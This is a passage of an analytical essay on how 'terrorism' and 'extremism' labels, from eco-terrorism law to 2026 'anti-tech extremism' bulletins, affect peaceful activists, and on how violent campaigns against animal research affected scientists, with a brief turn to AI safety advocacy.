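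Lewis's figures average about $100,000 per act, but the fires in San Diego and Colorado account for more than half of the total, so the typical act did much less damage. Carson, LaFree and Dugan (2012), in *Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, compiled 1,069 criminal incidents between 1970 and 2007 and classed only 17% of them as terrorism. That is about 180 incidents, close to the 189 that HSToday attributes to the two networks. People who hear of 1,100 acts in a speech about terrorism will probably imagine crimes more serious than breaking a fur shop's window.

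The ranking also depended on what the FBI chose to compare. Environmental saboteurs may well have committed more crimes than any other domestic extremists, but in 1995 one anti-government bomber killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Barack Obama, then a senator on the committee that heard Lewis in 2005, asked his colleagues not to equate the threat with other crimes that Americans faced. Lewis thought the absence of deaths was luck, since nobody can control a large fire once it has started. That was a good reason to pursue the arsonists urgently, but a weaker reason to rank them above people who had deliberately killed.

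### New offences and longer sentences

Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006, partly in response to a harassment campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals. The Act covers "animal enterprises" such as laboratories, farms, zoos, circuses and pet shops. It makes it a federal crime to intentionally damage their property in order to interfere with their work, or to use threats, vandalism or harassment to put people connected with them in reasonable fear of death or serious injury. Companies that do business with an animal enterprise have the same protection.

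The maximum sentence depends largely on the damage. It is one year if nobody was put in fear and the loss was $10,000 or less, five years for a larger loss, 10 years above $100,000 and 20 years above $1 million. Damage includes lost profits, except those from a lawful boycott. The Act also exempts peaceful picketing and other speech that the Constitution protects.

The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act does not ban animal rights activism, though its harshest critics sometimes write as if it did. The word "terrorism" in its title is harder to defend, because prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused tried to frighten the public or coerce a government. Two men who freed about 2,000 mink from an Illinois fur farm in 2013 pleaded guilty under the Act, and one was sentenced to three years in prison. They argued on appeal that it was irrational to label nonviolent people as terrorists, but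 the court upheld the law in 2017.

Five other activists challenged the Act, saying it had frightened them out of lawful protest. A federal appeals court dismissed their case in 2014, reasoning that the government had no intention of prosecuting what they wanted to do, so their fear was not reasonable enough to justify a lawsuit. Even if the court was right, that fear may still have kept the activists at home and left the movement with fewer protesters.

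For arson, prosecutors already had a more powerful tool in the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consult but need not follow. The guidelines combine a score for the seriousness of the crime with the offender's criminal record to produce a recommended sentence. For a first offender whose arson scores 24 points, the recommendation is 51 to 63 months. If the judge finds that the crime was a terrorist offence meant to influence or punish a government, the score rises by 12 points and the judge must calculate the recommendation as if the offender had the worst possible record. It then becomes 324 to 405 months, or 27 to nearly 34 years. The legal maximum for the offence may cap this, but the prospect of a much longer sentence gives a defendant a strong reason to plead guilty and testify against friends.

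Prosecutors asked for this increase against ten former members of an Earth Liberation Front cell in the Pacific Northwest. In 2007 Judge Ann Aiken considered each defendant's fires separately and applied the increase only to those whose fires were aimed at the government. The sentences ranged from about three to 13 years. Her approach was more careful than the public label, which is applied equally to fires at a government ranger station and a privately owned slaughterhouse.

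### Investigations of lawful groups

Some of the best evidence of how the label affected peaceful activists comes from the Justice Department itself. In September 2010 its Inspector General, an internal watchdog, published a review of FBI investigations between 2001 and 2006. The investigations concerned the environmental group Greenpeace, the animal rights group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), a Pittsburgh peace centre, the Catholic Worker movement and a Quaker activist.

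The Inspector General found no evidence that the FBI had chosen these targets because of their political views. But he found that agents had opened some investigations on weak evidence and let some run too long. The investigation involving Greenpeace stayed open for more than three years, well after the shareholder meetings that its subjects had supposedly planned to disrupt. Agents had also improperly kept information about lawful political activity.

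The FBI had also classified some cases of trespass, vandalism or nonviolent civil disobedience as "Acts of Terrorism". Its practice was to put the subjects of such investigations on a terrorist watch list, so someone planning a sit-in could end up on the same list as someone planning a bombing, even if no official had decided that the two were alike.

The review also described how a supervisor sent a new FBI agent to an anti-war rally in Pittsburgh in 2002, on a slow day after Thanksgiving, to see whether any terrorism suspects turned up. There was no good reason to expect any. The FBI later said, inaccurately, that the visit was part of a real investigation, and its director unwittingly repeated this to Congress.

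These findings are less sinister than many activists had suspected, though the FBI would have liked them to be more reassuring. Agents can spend years watching a movement they have no wish to suppress if the category they use is loosely defined and nobody requires them to close the case.

Donors and allies have their own reasons to be careful. PETA reported on a tax form that it had given $1,500 to the Earth Liberation Front in 2001, and its opponents cited the payment for years in demanding that it lose its tax exemption. PETA had chosen to send the money, so the criticism rested on more than guilt by association. But other charities could see how much trouble $1,500 had caused. A foundation might reasonably refuse a grant to an outspoken but lawful group because it could not be sure whom the group's members knew. Such refusals leave little trace, so it is hard to know how many there have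 been.

### Extinction Rebellion and the British police

A British police guide is an unusually clear example of an extremist label that officials withdrew. In November 2019 counterterrorism police in south-east England produced the 12-page guide to help teachers and other public employees recognise young people at risk of extremism. It listed Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that practises mass civil disobedience, alongside neo-Nazi and violent Islamist groups. The signs of risk included taking part in planned school walkouts, as many teenagers worried about the climate were doing at the time.

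*The Guardian* revealed the guide in January 2020. The police recalled it, called the listing an error of judgement, and said they did not consider Extinction Rebellion extremist. The home secretary, Priti Patel, still defended the police for considering a range of security risks. A week later the newspaper found that another counterterrorism document, on signs and symbols, included the emblems of Greenpeace and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. The police replied that it was meant to help officers identify groups they might meet and did not imply that all of them were extremist.

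Not everyone who had read the guide heard about the recall. British teachers have a legal duty to help prevent people from being drawn into terrorism, and a cautious teacher who has seen a group's name on a police list may remember it long after forgetting the correction.

In France, the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, accused protesters of "ecoterrorism" after clashes at a protest against a reservoir in 2022. In June 2023, the government ordered the dissolution of Les Soulèvements de la Terre, one of the groups behind the protests. France's highest administrative court overturned the order that November. The judges accepted that the group had encouraged violence against property, but thought dissolving it was disproportionate.

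### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. In some of them, officials used a category new to most readers, "anti-tech violent extremism". The phrase did not appear in any public report on domestic extremism from either the department or the FBI, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*.

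In the most quoted passage, New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that the "chaotic atmosphere" created by AI over the next five years could fuel large protests that turn into civil unrest and violent extremism. The bureau also drew attention to the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, the blogger at the centre of the Zizians, although that case is a poor guide to what opponents of AI are likely to do.

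Other officials, at several fusion centres, monitored ordinary local politics, including town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres. Riethmüller's *Internal documents* describes how their reports also covered demonstrations against Tesla and a non-profit's video about the harms of data centres. The same collection included a much more alarming report, from a private company that monitors social media for the authorities, about a Discord server where people called for violence against technology executives and power plants. Police would be negligent to ignore such calls, but responding to them does not require monitoring budget meetings.

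A regional bulletin in Virginia warned that anti-government extremists influenced by conspiracy theories might scout technology sites before an attack. Officials' list of suspicious behaviours included taking photographs, observing security arrangements and attending demonstrations, which are all common at lawful protests, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, called suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable" and said they let officers see what they want to see.

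Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a million people oppose data centres, ten of them are planning an attack, and nine of those ten photograph their target first. Suppose also that 5% of the peaceful opponents take similar photographs, perhaps for a campaign leaflet. Police who investigated everyone who took such photographs would have about 50,000 suspects, of whom roughly one in 5,600 would be a plotter. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result, because plotters are much rarer than peaceful opponents who take photographs. Photography becomes useful evidence only when combined with something peaceful opponents seldom do, such as buying the ingredients for a bomb.

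The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a similar bulletin from late 2025. Philadelphia police had monitored social media posts that criticised AI data centres, and officials at the region's intelligence centre judged that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" the facilities. They wrote this months before the shots at the councilman's house in Indianapolis and the attack on Altman's home. Those attacks arguably justified their concern, though neither attacker targeted a data centre.

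The WIRED documents do not show that the government has outlawed criticism of AI or that it regards most critics as extremists. Journalists picked the striking passages from more than 1,000 pages, which many offices wrote for different purposes. An analyst's note about a town hall is also not a criminal investigation. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and federal crimes. But according to the Inspector General's review of the earlier period, the FBI mishandled peaceful groups even though it had no policy of targeting dissent, so the lack of such a policy today offers limited reassurance.

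Recent federal policy adds to the concern. A presidential memorandum directs federal agencies to investigate political violence with a focus on views such as "anti-capitalism", and the administration's counterterrorism strategy of May 2026 placed violent left-wing extremists among the country's top threats. In September the Justice Department warned that people who further the "goals of a foreign power" in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, infers that the warning was aimed at opponents of AI, because President Trump had just begun blaming China for opposition to AI. That inference may be wrong, since the warning named no particular protests. Still, an activist who reads the warning and Trump's accusation in the same week might well hesitate to organise a march.

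### The record of attacks so far

A new category is easier to defend if it describes a real pattern of violence. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. The comparison is useful because most grievances never produce a terrorist movement, however angry people are.

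The record of attacks and plots depends heavily on who counts as anti-AI. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) lists many recent attacks in Europe and North America. The table combines some of the main ones with a June plot described in The National and the Miami Herald.

| Date | Incident | Claimed or reported motive |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Arson at the construction site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France | The owner's alleged role in surveillance and war |
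| January 2026 | Sabotage of power cables in Berlin, which cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses | Fossil fuels and the energy demands of AI |
| April 6, 2026 | Thirteen shots at a councilman's home in Indianapolis | A planned data centre |
| April 7, 2026 | Incendiary devices at a research site in Pisa, Italy, and electrical facilities near Bourges, France | Links between technology, research and warfare |
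| April 10, 2026 | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco | Extinction by AI |
| June 2026 | Foiled plot against an event at the White House | Several grievances, including data centres and American support for Israel |

Only one of the six incidents had anything to do with extinction. Anarchists claimed the three European attacks, and they objected to AI mainly as a tool of governments, armies and corporations. If an official counts all six as "anti-tech extremism" and reports a trend, a journalist who illustrates it with a picture of Moreno-Gama will give readers the impression that AI safety advocates are behind it.

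Lubrano thinks that these attacks show people converging on similar targets and that calling them a coordinated campaign would be misleading. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* likewise says that the two American attacks in April "do not establish a unified movement", but argues that they expose a threat that existing counterterrorism categories may miss.

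The violence has continued since. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September 2026 protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported that month that local officials were receiving threats and police were arresting residents at public meetings. A threat to a councillor's family and an arrest at a meeting both make a dispute look more dangerous, but the arrest may only mean that someone refused to stop talking when their time ran out.

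Officials also have reason not to rely on the Earth Liberation Front's record of killing nobody. Jesse Humpal's review of extremist attacks on American infrastructure and businesses since 1970, summarised in *CTC Sentinel* (2026), traces a shift from arson by secret cells towards firearms and other methods more likely to kill. The shooting in Indianapolis, in which a man fired 13 bullets into an occupied house, fits that pattern.

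### Does the label prevent violence or feed it?

Officials need a way to connect attacks that share a motive, and Lubrano wants researchers to recode the cases in their databases that analysts have misclassified, as they often did with the Unabomber. He uses the term "anti-technology extremism" himself, but he objects to applying it to critics who want regulation, transparency or a say in what gets built near their homes.

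Lubrano warns that treating such critics as a threat could push some of them towards violence. Anti-technology extremists already believe that a technological elite uses surveillance to control everyone else. If police monitor a woman who spoke at a planning meeting, an extremist can show her the police file as proof. Lubrano also notes that some movements want to dismantle the whole technological system but use only lawful or nonviolent means.

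Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, joined Lubrano in this warning at a panel in Washington in July 2026. He partly blamed technology executives, whose talk of an unstoppable transformation can leave vulnerable people feeling that violence is their only recourse. According to The National, he also complained that executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists. He thought New York's temporary halt to data centre construction, during which the state would study the effects on water and the environment, could reduce the anger by making somebody answerable for those effects.

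If any new law counts as a victory for a firebomber, the industry can use his attack to argue against every peaceful campaigner who wanted the law before he acted. Governments have a reason not to reward violence, but they can avoid rewarding it by judging a proposal on its merits, as they would have done without the attack.

The claim that labels feed violence is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Earth Liberation Front fits the claim poorly, because its attacks in the United States became much rarer after the mid-2000s, when officials were using the word "eco-terrorism" most freely. Arrests probably explain more of that decline than the label does. Investigators broke up the Pacific Northwest cell by persuading one of the arsonists to record conversations with his former friends, who then faced decades in prison. They relied on ordinary detective work on particular fires,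 and surveillance of Greenpeace did not help them.

Defenders of wider monitoring can point to a study, cited in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association does not show that the fear causes the support, since people who distrust every institution might score highly on both. Far more people also express support for violence in surveys than commit it. The finding is a reason to take the problem seriously, but police can't use it to decide which fearful people to watch.

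Fewer studies test how the label itself changes attitudes. *The War of the Words* (Dunn, Moore and Nosek, 2005) found that small differences in how a news report described violence could affect whether readers saw it as terrorism, and so change their attitudes to it and memory of it. The study dealt with coverage of the war in Iraq, where the violence was far worse than arson at a ski lodge. A direct test for AI would give people the same account of a protest at a data centre, call the protesters "residents" in one version and "anti-tech extremists" in another, and then ask about a separate, peaceful group that wants AI regulation. It is reasonable to expect the label to harm moderates, but without such a test nobody can say by how much.

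The Counter Extremism Project suggests that investigators look for a specific target, reconnaissance and the capability to attack, rather than treat opposition to AI as a warning sign by itself. That standard would have covered the server where people discussed killing executives, but not the town halls. It would also make it easier for activists to report threats. The moderators of a forum like PauseAI's are among the few people likely to notice when a member starts asking about violence, and they will be slower to call the police if they expect the police to open a file on every other member.

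## Standing with scientists: what attacks on animal research did

The harassment campaign that helped bring about the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act began in Britain, and its targets included scientists. Scientists are among the people that opponents of animal experiments most need to persuade, because they choose which experiments to propose and advise governments on whether the alternatives work. Attacks can intimidate scientists into giving up their work. They can also lead researchers to unite behind a colleague, and those with doubts about animal experiments to stop voicing them.

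### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Activists launched Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest contract animal-testing company. For *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*, Ellefsen and Busher (2020) interviewed 20 SHAC organisers, most of whom had been imprisoned for their activism. The campaign had an open wing that held demonstrations and circulated information about targets, and an underground wing that burned cars, threw bricks through windows and threatened to harm people's children.

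The campaign concentrated on Huntingdon's shareholders, customers and suppliers, who could escape the trouble by ending one contract, and made little attempt to win an argument with its scientists. A former activist recalled that ten people once visited a London company during a reception for investors, and one kicked over a table of champagne. The next day the activist read in the *Financial Times* that witnesses had been terrified, and the company dropped Huntingdon. More than 250 companies eventually did the same. In July 2001 Huntingdon was reportedly hours from bankruptcy when the government enabled the Bank of England to rescue it.

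That February, attackers had hit Brian Cass, Huntingdon's chief executive, over the head with a pickaxe handle outside his home. SHAC's spokeswoman condemned the assault, but some prominent activists, including the founder of the Animal Liberation Front, did not. In 2004 a separate group dug up the remains of a woman whose son-in-law co-owned a farm that bred guinea pigs for experiments, and refused to return them until the farm stopped. The owners gave in. Even a former Animal Liberation Front prisoner who admired the tactic called it a public relations disaster. CMS Law-Now's *New protection for businesses from animal rights extremists* (2005) quotes industry figures for 2004 that include 177 cases of property damage and nearly 180 demonstrations outside private homes.

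Rune Ellefsen's earlier study, *Deepening the Explanation of Radical Flank Effects* (2018), examined the campaign's violent fringe through interviews with moderate activists and Huntingdon executives. It found that the fringe's effects depended on the audience, according to Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’*. The attacks helped the campaign with companies. Many of Huntingdon's former partners claimed to have left for ethical reasons, but its executives said they had left out of fear. Public approval of SHAC fell as the violence grew, so the government could suppress the campaign with little opposition. Police went after the open organisers, who were easier to find than the arsonists and had not clearly denounced them. Businesses began to return to Huntingdon when the threat faded.

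Scientists were not among Ellefsen's audiences, and there is good reason to doubt that they would react as the companies did. A neuroscientist who has studied monkeys for 20 years has much more reason to resist than a bank or a courier firm, which can drop one client without changing its opinion of anything. She would have to give up her expertise, and perhaps admit that the work had been wrong.

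### The 2005 law and the fall in attacks

Parliament responded with the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005*, which made it a crime to commit or threaten certain unlawful acts in order to harm an animal research organisation by making someone break or end a contract. The maximum sentence was five years. Newton objected in *Off balance* that when the target was animal research, the law made serious crimes of minor offences and even of some acts that had only been grounds for a civil lawsuit.

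Attacks and lawful protests in Britain both declined steadily between 2006 and 2010. It is hard to say how much the new law contributed. In May 2007 about 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in three countries and arrested SHAC's founders, but prosecutors charged them and others with conspiracy to blackmail, an older offence with a maximum of 14 years. Ellefsen and Busher also found that organisers had come to think they needed public support and could not win it by frightening people. SHAC closed in 2014. Ellefsen (2021) concluded in *The Unintended Consequences of Escalated Repression* that the crackdown also discouraged lawful protest, radicalised some activists and for a time left the targets worse off.

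### Cambridge and Oxford

In January 2004 Cambridge University abandoned plans for a primate research centre. The estimated cost had risen from £24 million to £32 million, partly because of the security it would need, and the university already expected a £19 million deficit over two years, according to The Independent's *Cambridge scraps plan for primate experiment centre*. *Primate centre 'was set to fail'* (Fazackerley, 2004) reported that Colin Blakemore, the head of the Medical Research Council, thought the plan had been doomed from the start because the site was on the same road as Huntingdon. Intimidation contributed to the decision, but a richer university with a better site might have gone ahead.

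The campaigners moved on to Oxford, where the university was building an animal laboratory. In January 2006, 16-year-old Laurie Pycroft came across one of their demonstrations and stood beside it with a homemade sign supporting the laboratory. He and a group of Oxford students then founded Pro-Test, which held its first rally that February. *Pro-Test 10 Year Anniversary*, an account by Understanding Animal Research, an organisation that promotes such research, puts the turnout at nearly 1,000, compared with just over 200 at the opposing march. Bloomfield (2006), in *Scientists rally behind teenage Pro-Tester*, reported only "hundreds" of demonstrators. John Stein, an Oxford physiologist who recorded the brain activity of monkeys to study dyslexia, spoke at the rally despite threats.

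In *Don't be cowed over vital work that saves lives* (2006), Pycroft complained of the "deafening silence" from the research side. Pycroft, a teenager from outside the university, had no laboratory that arsonists could target, which may be why he spoke up before most Oxford professors did. The Oxford laboratory opened in 2008.

### Los Angeles

Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studied how the brains of macaque monkeys process what they see. After activists harassed him and his family, he sent the Animal Liberation Front an e-mail in August 2006 with the subject line "You win", promising to stop this research (Erlandson, 2006, *Researcher vows to stop using animals*). Two months earlier, someone had left an explosive device that failed to go off outside a house in Bel-Air, apparently mistaking it for a UCLA psychiatrist's home.

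The attacks on Ringach's colleagues continued after his e-mail. In October 2007 activists used a garden hose to flood the home of Edythe London, who studied nicotine addiction, and four months later somebody set off a firebomb on her porch. In March 2009 David Jentsch, who gave monkeys methamphetamine to study addiction, woke to find his car on fire. The Los Angeles Times' *UCLA professor stands up to violent animal rights activists* (2009) reported at least ten arsons, attempted arsons and acts of vandalism against UCLA researchers in three years.

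Jentsch had heard many times that answering the attackers would only give them credibility. He decided that silence hadn't made anyone safer, founded a local version of Pro-Test, and led more than 400 people through the campus that April. About 40 opponents of animal research demonstrated nearby. Some marchers would not give reporters their names, and one psychology professor explained, "I have children," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists, supporters rally at UCLA for animal research*.

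After activists stopped his experiments, Ringach joined the public defence of animal research. Scientific American's *Scientists targeted by opponents of animal research speak out* reported that he and Jentsch wrote a commentary that year calling on scientists to condemn the extremists together. In February 2010 the two organised a panel debate on the ethics of animal research.

The attacks also made it harder for peaceful critics to talk with scientists. Jentsch agreed to debate only people who did not condone violence. That excluded Jerry Vlasak, a physician who often spoke for the animal rights movement and said that harming Jentsch would be morally justifiable if it made him stop. Michael Budkie, who addressed the counter-demonstration, said he supported only peaceful protest but, on his lawyer's advice, declined to discuss the attacks. A frightened scientist might have taken his silence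 for approval.

### What scientists told *Nature*

In January 2011 the journal *Nature* e-mailed about 20,000 biologists and received 980 replies to a poll on animal research. Cressey (2011), in *Animal research*, gives the results by region. Adding the regions together produces these totals:

| Who answered | Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal researchers | Activists had negatively affected them or someone they knew | 169 of 689 | 25% |
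| Those 169 | Changed the direction or practice of their research as a result | 26 of 169 | 15% |
| Animal researchers | Had had misgivings about the role of animals in their research | 107 of 689 | 16% |
| Those 107 | Changed what they were doing because of their misgivings | 54 of 107 | 50% |
| Animal researchers | Felt free to discuss ethical concerns with colleagues | 641 of 689 | 93% |
| Everyone | Polarised views make it difficult to voice a nuanced opinion | 711 of 980 | 73% |

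Fewer than 4% of the animal researchers had changed their work because of activism, while about twice as many had changed it because of their own misgivings. This suggests that more researchers changed their work out of conscience than out of fear, though some of those misgivings may have begun with a book or a peaceful campaign from the movement.

The poll probably misses some of the intimidation. A person who left science after a firebomb would not have received the e-mail. Among respondents who didn't work with animals, *Nature* asked only the 59 who had been affected by activists, or knew someone who had, whether activists had influenced their choice of research. Five said yes. Fear may also matter most in a few fields. One American academic wrote of being "much less willing" to study primates after violent protests, and only 38 primate researchers answered the poll.

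Other features of the poll could exaggerate the problem. At most 5% of the people invited responded, and those with strong feelings about activists were probably more likely to reply. The question about being affected included "anyone you know", so a dozen people in one department could answer yes because of a single attack.

Only 66 respondents worked in Britain, too few for precise conclusions, but their answers fit the history. About 38% said activity against researchers had fallen over the previous five years, and 20% said it had risen. In the United States, 7% said it had fallen and 42% said it had risen. Even so, 79% of the British respondents agreed that activists were a real threat to essential research, compared with 58% of the whole sample. This suggests that scientists remember a frightening campaign for some time after it weakens.

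### Doubts that stay private

The most common complaint in the poll was that polarisation made it hard to voice a mixed opinion, such as supporting most animal research but not all of it. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said this, even though almost all the animal researchers could discuss ethical concerns with colleagues. If scientists share their doubts only with colleagues, outsiders will think scientists are more united than they are. A movement that wants to end the least defensible experiments then has trouble finding the scientists who agree.

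*Scientists share thoughts on animal research* (Ainsworth, 2006) reports a *Nature* poll of nearly 1,700 researchers in 2006, many of whom already felt that pressure from the animal rights movement and others made it difficult to speak publicly. In LabLit's *An anonymous researcher on animal experimentation*, a British researcher said that the stock answer in public was about curing cancer or saving premature babies, and that nobody mentioned simply being curious about what part of the brain does. Scientists were therefore hiding ordinary motives such as curiosity, as well as their doubts.

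The question about polarisation did not cover who was responsible for it, and violent activists were not the only cause. Solidarity among scientists can also silence people. In December 2025 the Labour MP Olivia Blake, a biomedical scientist who had worked in animal laboratories, spoke in a parliamentary debate about new limits on protest at research sites. She admitted she was anxious that people would call her a hypocrite or "a traitor to my scientific comrades", according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Public Order Act 2023 (Interference With Use or Operation of Key* (2025). When a profession feels under attack, a colleague who agrees with even part of the critics' case can look disloyal.

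Solidarity did seem to make scientists more open about their work in general. In 2006, 29% of researchers told *Nature* that their institutions encouraged them to discuss their work with the public. By 2011, 55% of animal researchers said the same, Cressey reported. The two polls had different samples, so the true change may be smaller. Defending animal research more publicly also doesn't help anyone express reservations about it.

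### What the British public thought

Ipsos MORI's *Views on the use of animals in scientific research* (2012) tracks British opinion during the campaign, surveying about 1,000 people each time. It defines objectors as people who reject all animal experiments on welfare grounds, want the government to ban them, or both. Their share fell from 39% in 2002 to 29% in 2006, while attacks were reaching their peak, then rose to 37% by 2012, while attacks were declining.

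Both changes are too large to be chance differences between samples, and they are what one would expect if violence damaged the cause. But a simple comparison over ten years can't show that it did. After 2006, scientists became more visible and more people took up veganism, and either could have affected opinion without the violence. It is fair to conclude that the most violent years did not visibly turn the public against animal research.

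The campaign did not destroy trust in researchers either. The share of the public who trusted scientists not to cause animals unnecessary suffering rose from 29% in 1999, when SHAC began, to 54% in 2010, then fell to 45% in 2014. But the need for security may have harmed scientists' reputation, because a laboratory that removes its sign to avoid a firebomb looks as though it has something to hide. In a separate 2014 survey, 44% described organisations that use animals in research as "secretive" and only 8% as "open", according to Times Higher Education.

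Much of the caution about publicity may be unnecessary. *Public controversy and citizens’ attitude formation about animal research* reports experiments in which a single critical news story barely changed people's views. It advises researchers to stay calm about bad press but to take personal threats seriously and support colleagues who receive them.

### Did moderate reform suffer?

Most moderate reform of animal research follows the "three Rs", which the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Replacement means using methods that need no animals, such as cells in a dish. Reduction means getting the same information from fewer animals, often through better statistics. Refinement means causing less pain and distress, for example with better anaesthetics or housing. A scientist can support all three without saying that animal research is wrong.

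The British government set up a national centre for the three Rs, the NC3Rs, in 2004, the year of the stolen remains and Cambridge's retreat, so the violence evidently did not make moderate reform impossible. A House of Lords committee had already recommended such a centre in 2002, on grounds of science and welfare, and there is no evidence that the attacks hastened it. The case therefore gives no support to the idea that violence made ministers look for a respectable compromise, as Haines argued about civil rights laws.

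Progress was slow and at first hard to see. In 2012 two-thirds of the public had not heard of the centre, although 76% wanted more research into alternatives. The number of animal procedures in Britain rose from under three million in 2004 to more than four million in 2013, largely because scientists bred more genetically modified mice. The number then fell to 2.64 million in 2024, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Most of that fall came after SHAC closed, so intimidation probably did not cause it.

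In November 2025 the government published its first strategy for replacing animals in science. It aims to cut the use of dogs and primates in tests of human medicines by at least 35% by 2030. The RSPCA (2025), Britain's largest animal welfare charity, cautiously welcomed the plan, saying it included many measures the charity had long requested. Some academics called the targets unrealistic and arbitrary, according to Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests ‘push too hard’, scientists warn*. Scientists can take either side of this ordinary policy dispute without fearing for their children.

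The greater loss for peaceful campaigners was to their right to protest. In 2005 Animal Aid and other lawful groups had to lobby the House of Lords to protect peaceful protest from the new law, and Animal Aid (2005) said that peers amended the bill significantly. Since February 2026, a law protecting "key national infrastructure" has also covered life science sites in England and Wales, so protesters who disrupt them can be prosecuted. Magee and Newbrook (2026), in *Life sciences designated key national infrastructure in England and Wales*, say that peaceful protest is unaffected. Animal Aid disagrees, and the High Court has allowed it to challenge the rules, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court grants permission for judicial review challenge to public order regulations*.

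Ministers cited recent disruption, not the attacks of 20 years ago, to justify the new rules, so SHAC is at most part of the reason for them. Moderate reform continued despite the violence, but moderate protesters suffered some of its consequences.

### When scientists become the activists

Scientists who join a movement may make it more credible, but only if they keep their own credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether advocacy damages a scientist's credibility by having 1,235 Americans each read one of six statements by an invented climate scientist. The statements ranged from a report of a finding to an endorsement of a specific policy. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants, not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. No statement changed people's trust in climate scientists in general.

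People seem to have objected to one particular policy rather than to advocacy itself. But the experiment tested a written statement, and many people dislike protesters gluing themselves to roads, even if the protesters are scientists. Stuart Capstick and colleagues (2022) argued in *Nature Climate Change* that civil disobedience by scientists can be especially persuasive, because the public trusts them and can see that they are taking a risk. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Researchers could do so by describing the same blockade to all participants, varying whether the person arrested is a climate scientist or a shop assistant, and measuring trust in climate science afterwards.

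Fabian Dablander and colleagues (2024) surveyed 9,220 scientists in 115 countries about their response to climate change, and roughly a tenth said they had taken part in civil disobedience. The true share is probably lower, because scientists who care about the climate were probably more likely to answer. Still, the survey shows that such protest is no longer limited to a few eccentrics.

Employers may be less tolerant than the public. In December 2022 Rose Abramoff, the climate scientist who would redefine nonviolence, and a colleague unfurled a banner at a large scientific conference in Chicago, urging other scientists to leave their laboratories and act. The protest lasted less than a minute and nobody was hurt. The organisers expelled them both, and Abramoff's employer, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, dismissed her the following month. A young researcher who heard about it would learn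 that protesting can put a scientist's job at risk, but little about how it affects public trust.

### What AI researchers think

We lack good evidence on how AI researchers regard AI safety activists. The best-known surveys cover the technology instead. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. A researcher who gave both answers could either admire PauseAI or think it hysterical.

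These figures nevertheless suggest an important difference from animal research. More than 90% of *Nature*'s respondents thought animal experiments were essential, so activists had few potential allies among them. A large minority of AI researchers share safety advocates' fear to some degree, so the advocates have more to lose if those researchers go quiet. An engineer who worries about extinction may stop saying so at lunch if her colleagues have just spent a week behind extra security guards. Blake's anxiety about seeming a traitor also makes it easier to believe that laboratories would, as predicted, keep sympathisers away from their leaders after violence.

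Intimidation is also less likely to work on AI companies than it was on Huntingdon. SHAC succeeded when the companies it targeted had little to lose by dropping Huntingdon, a modest client. A chip maker or data centre builder earns billions from the leading AI companies, so it would lose far more by dropping them.

An inexpensive survey adapted from *Nature*'s questions could measure the effect on AI researchers. It could cover whether activists had affected them or someone they knew, whether they had changed their work as a result, and whether they found it difficult to voice a mixed opinion about AI risk. It should include separate questions about peaceful protesters, violent ones, and pressure from employers, because *Nature*'s poll did not separate these influences. It is too late to collect answers from before the attack on Altman's home, but a survey now would provide a baseline for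 any future attack.

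## Standing with policymakers: nuclear disarmament, nuclear power and AI

Unlike scientists, legislators who distrust a movement can summon its members and question them about their associates, as happened to American campaigners against nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. The fringe that worried officials was communist rather than violent. The charge was that these people took orders from Moscow, or agreed with it out of habit, and that their presence made disarmament a Soviet demand. One large group responded by barring communists, while another refused to bar anyone.

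### SANE bars communists

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, began in 1957 with a newspaper advertisement calling for an end to nuclear tests. Norman Cousins, editor of *Saturday Review*, wrote the advertisement and became co-chairman of the group. In May 1960, SANE drew nearly 20,000 people to Madison Square Garden, according to *Biggest peace rally in decade in New York* (Light, 1960). The speakers included Alf Landon, a former Republican candidate for president, and Norman Thomas, a socialist who had run for president six times.

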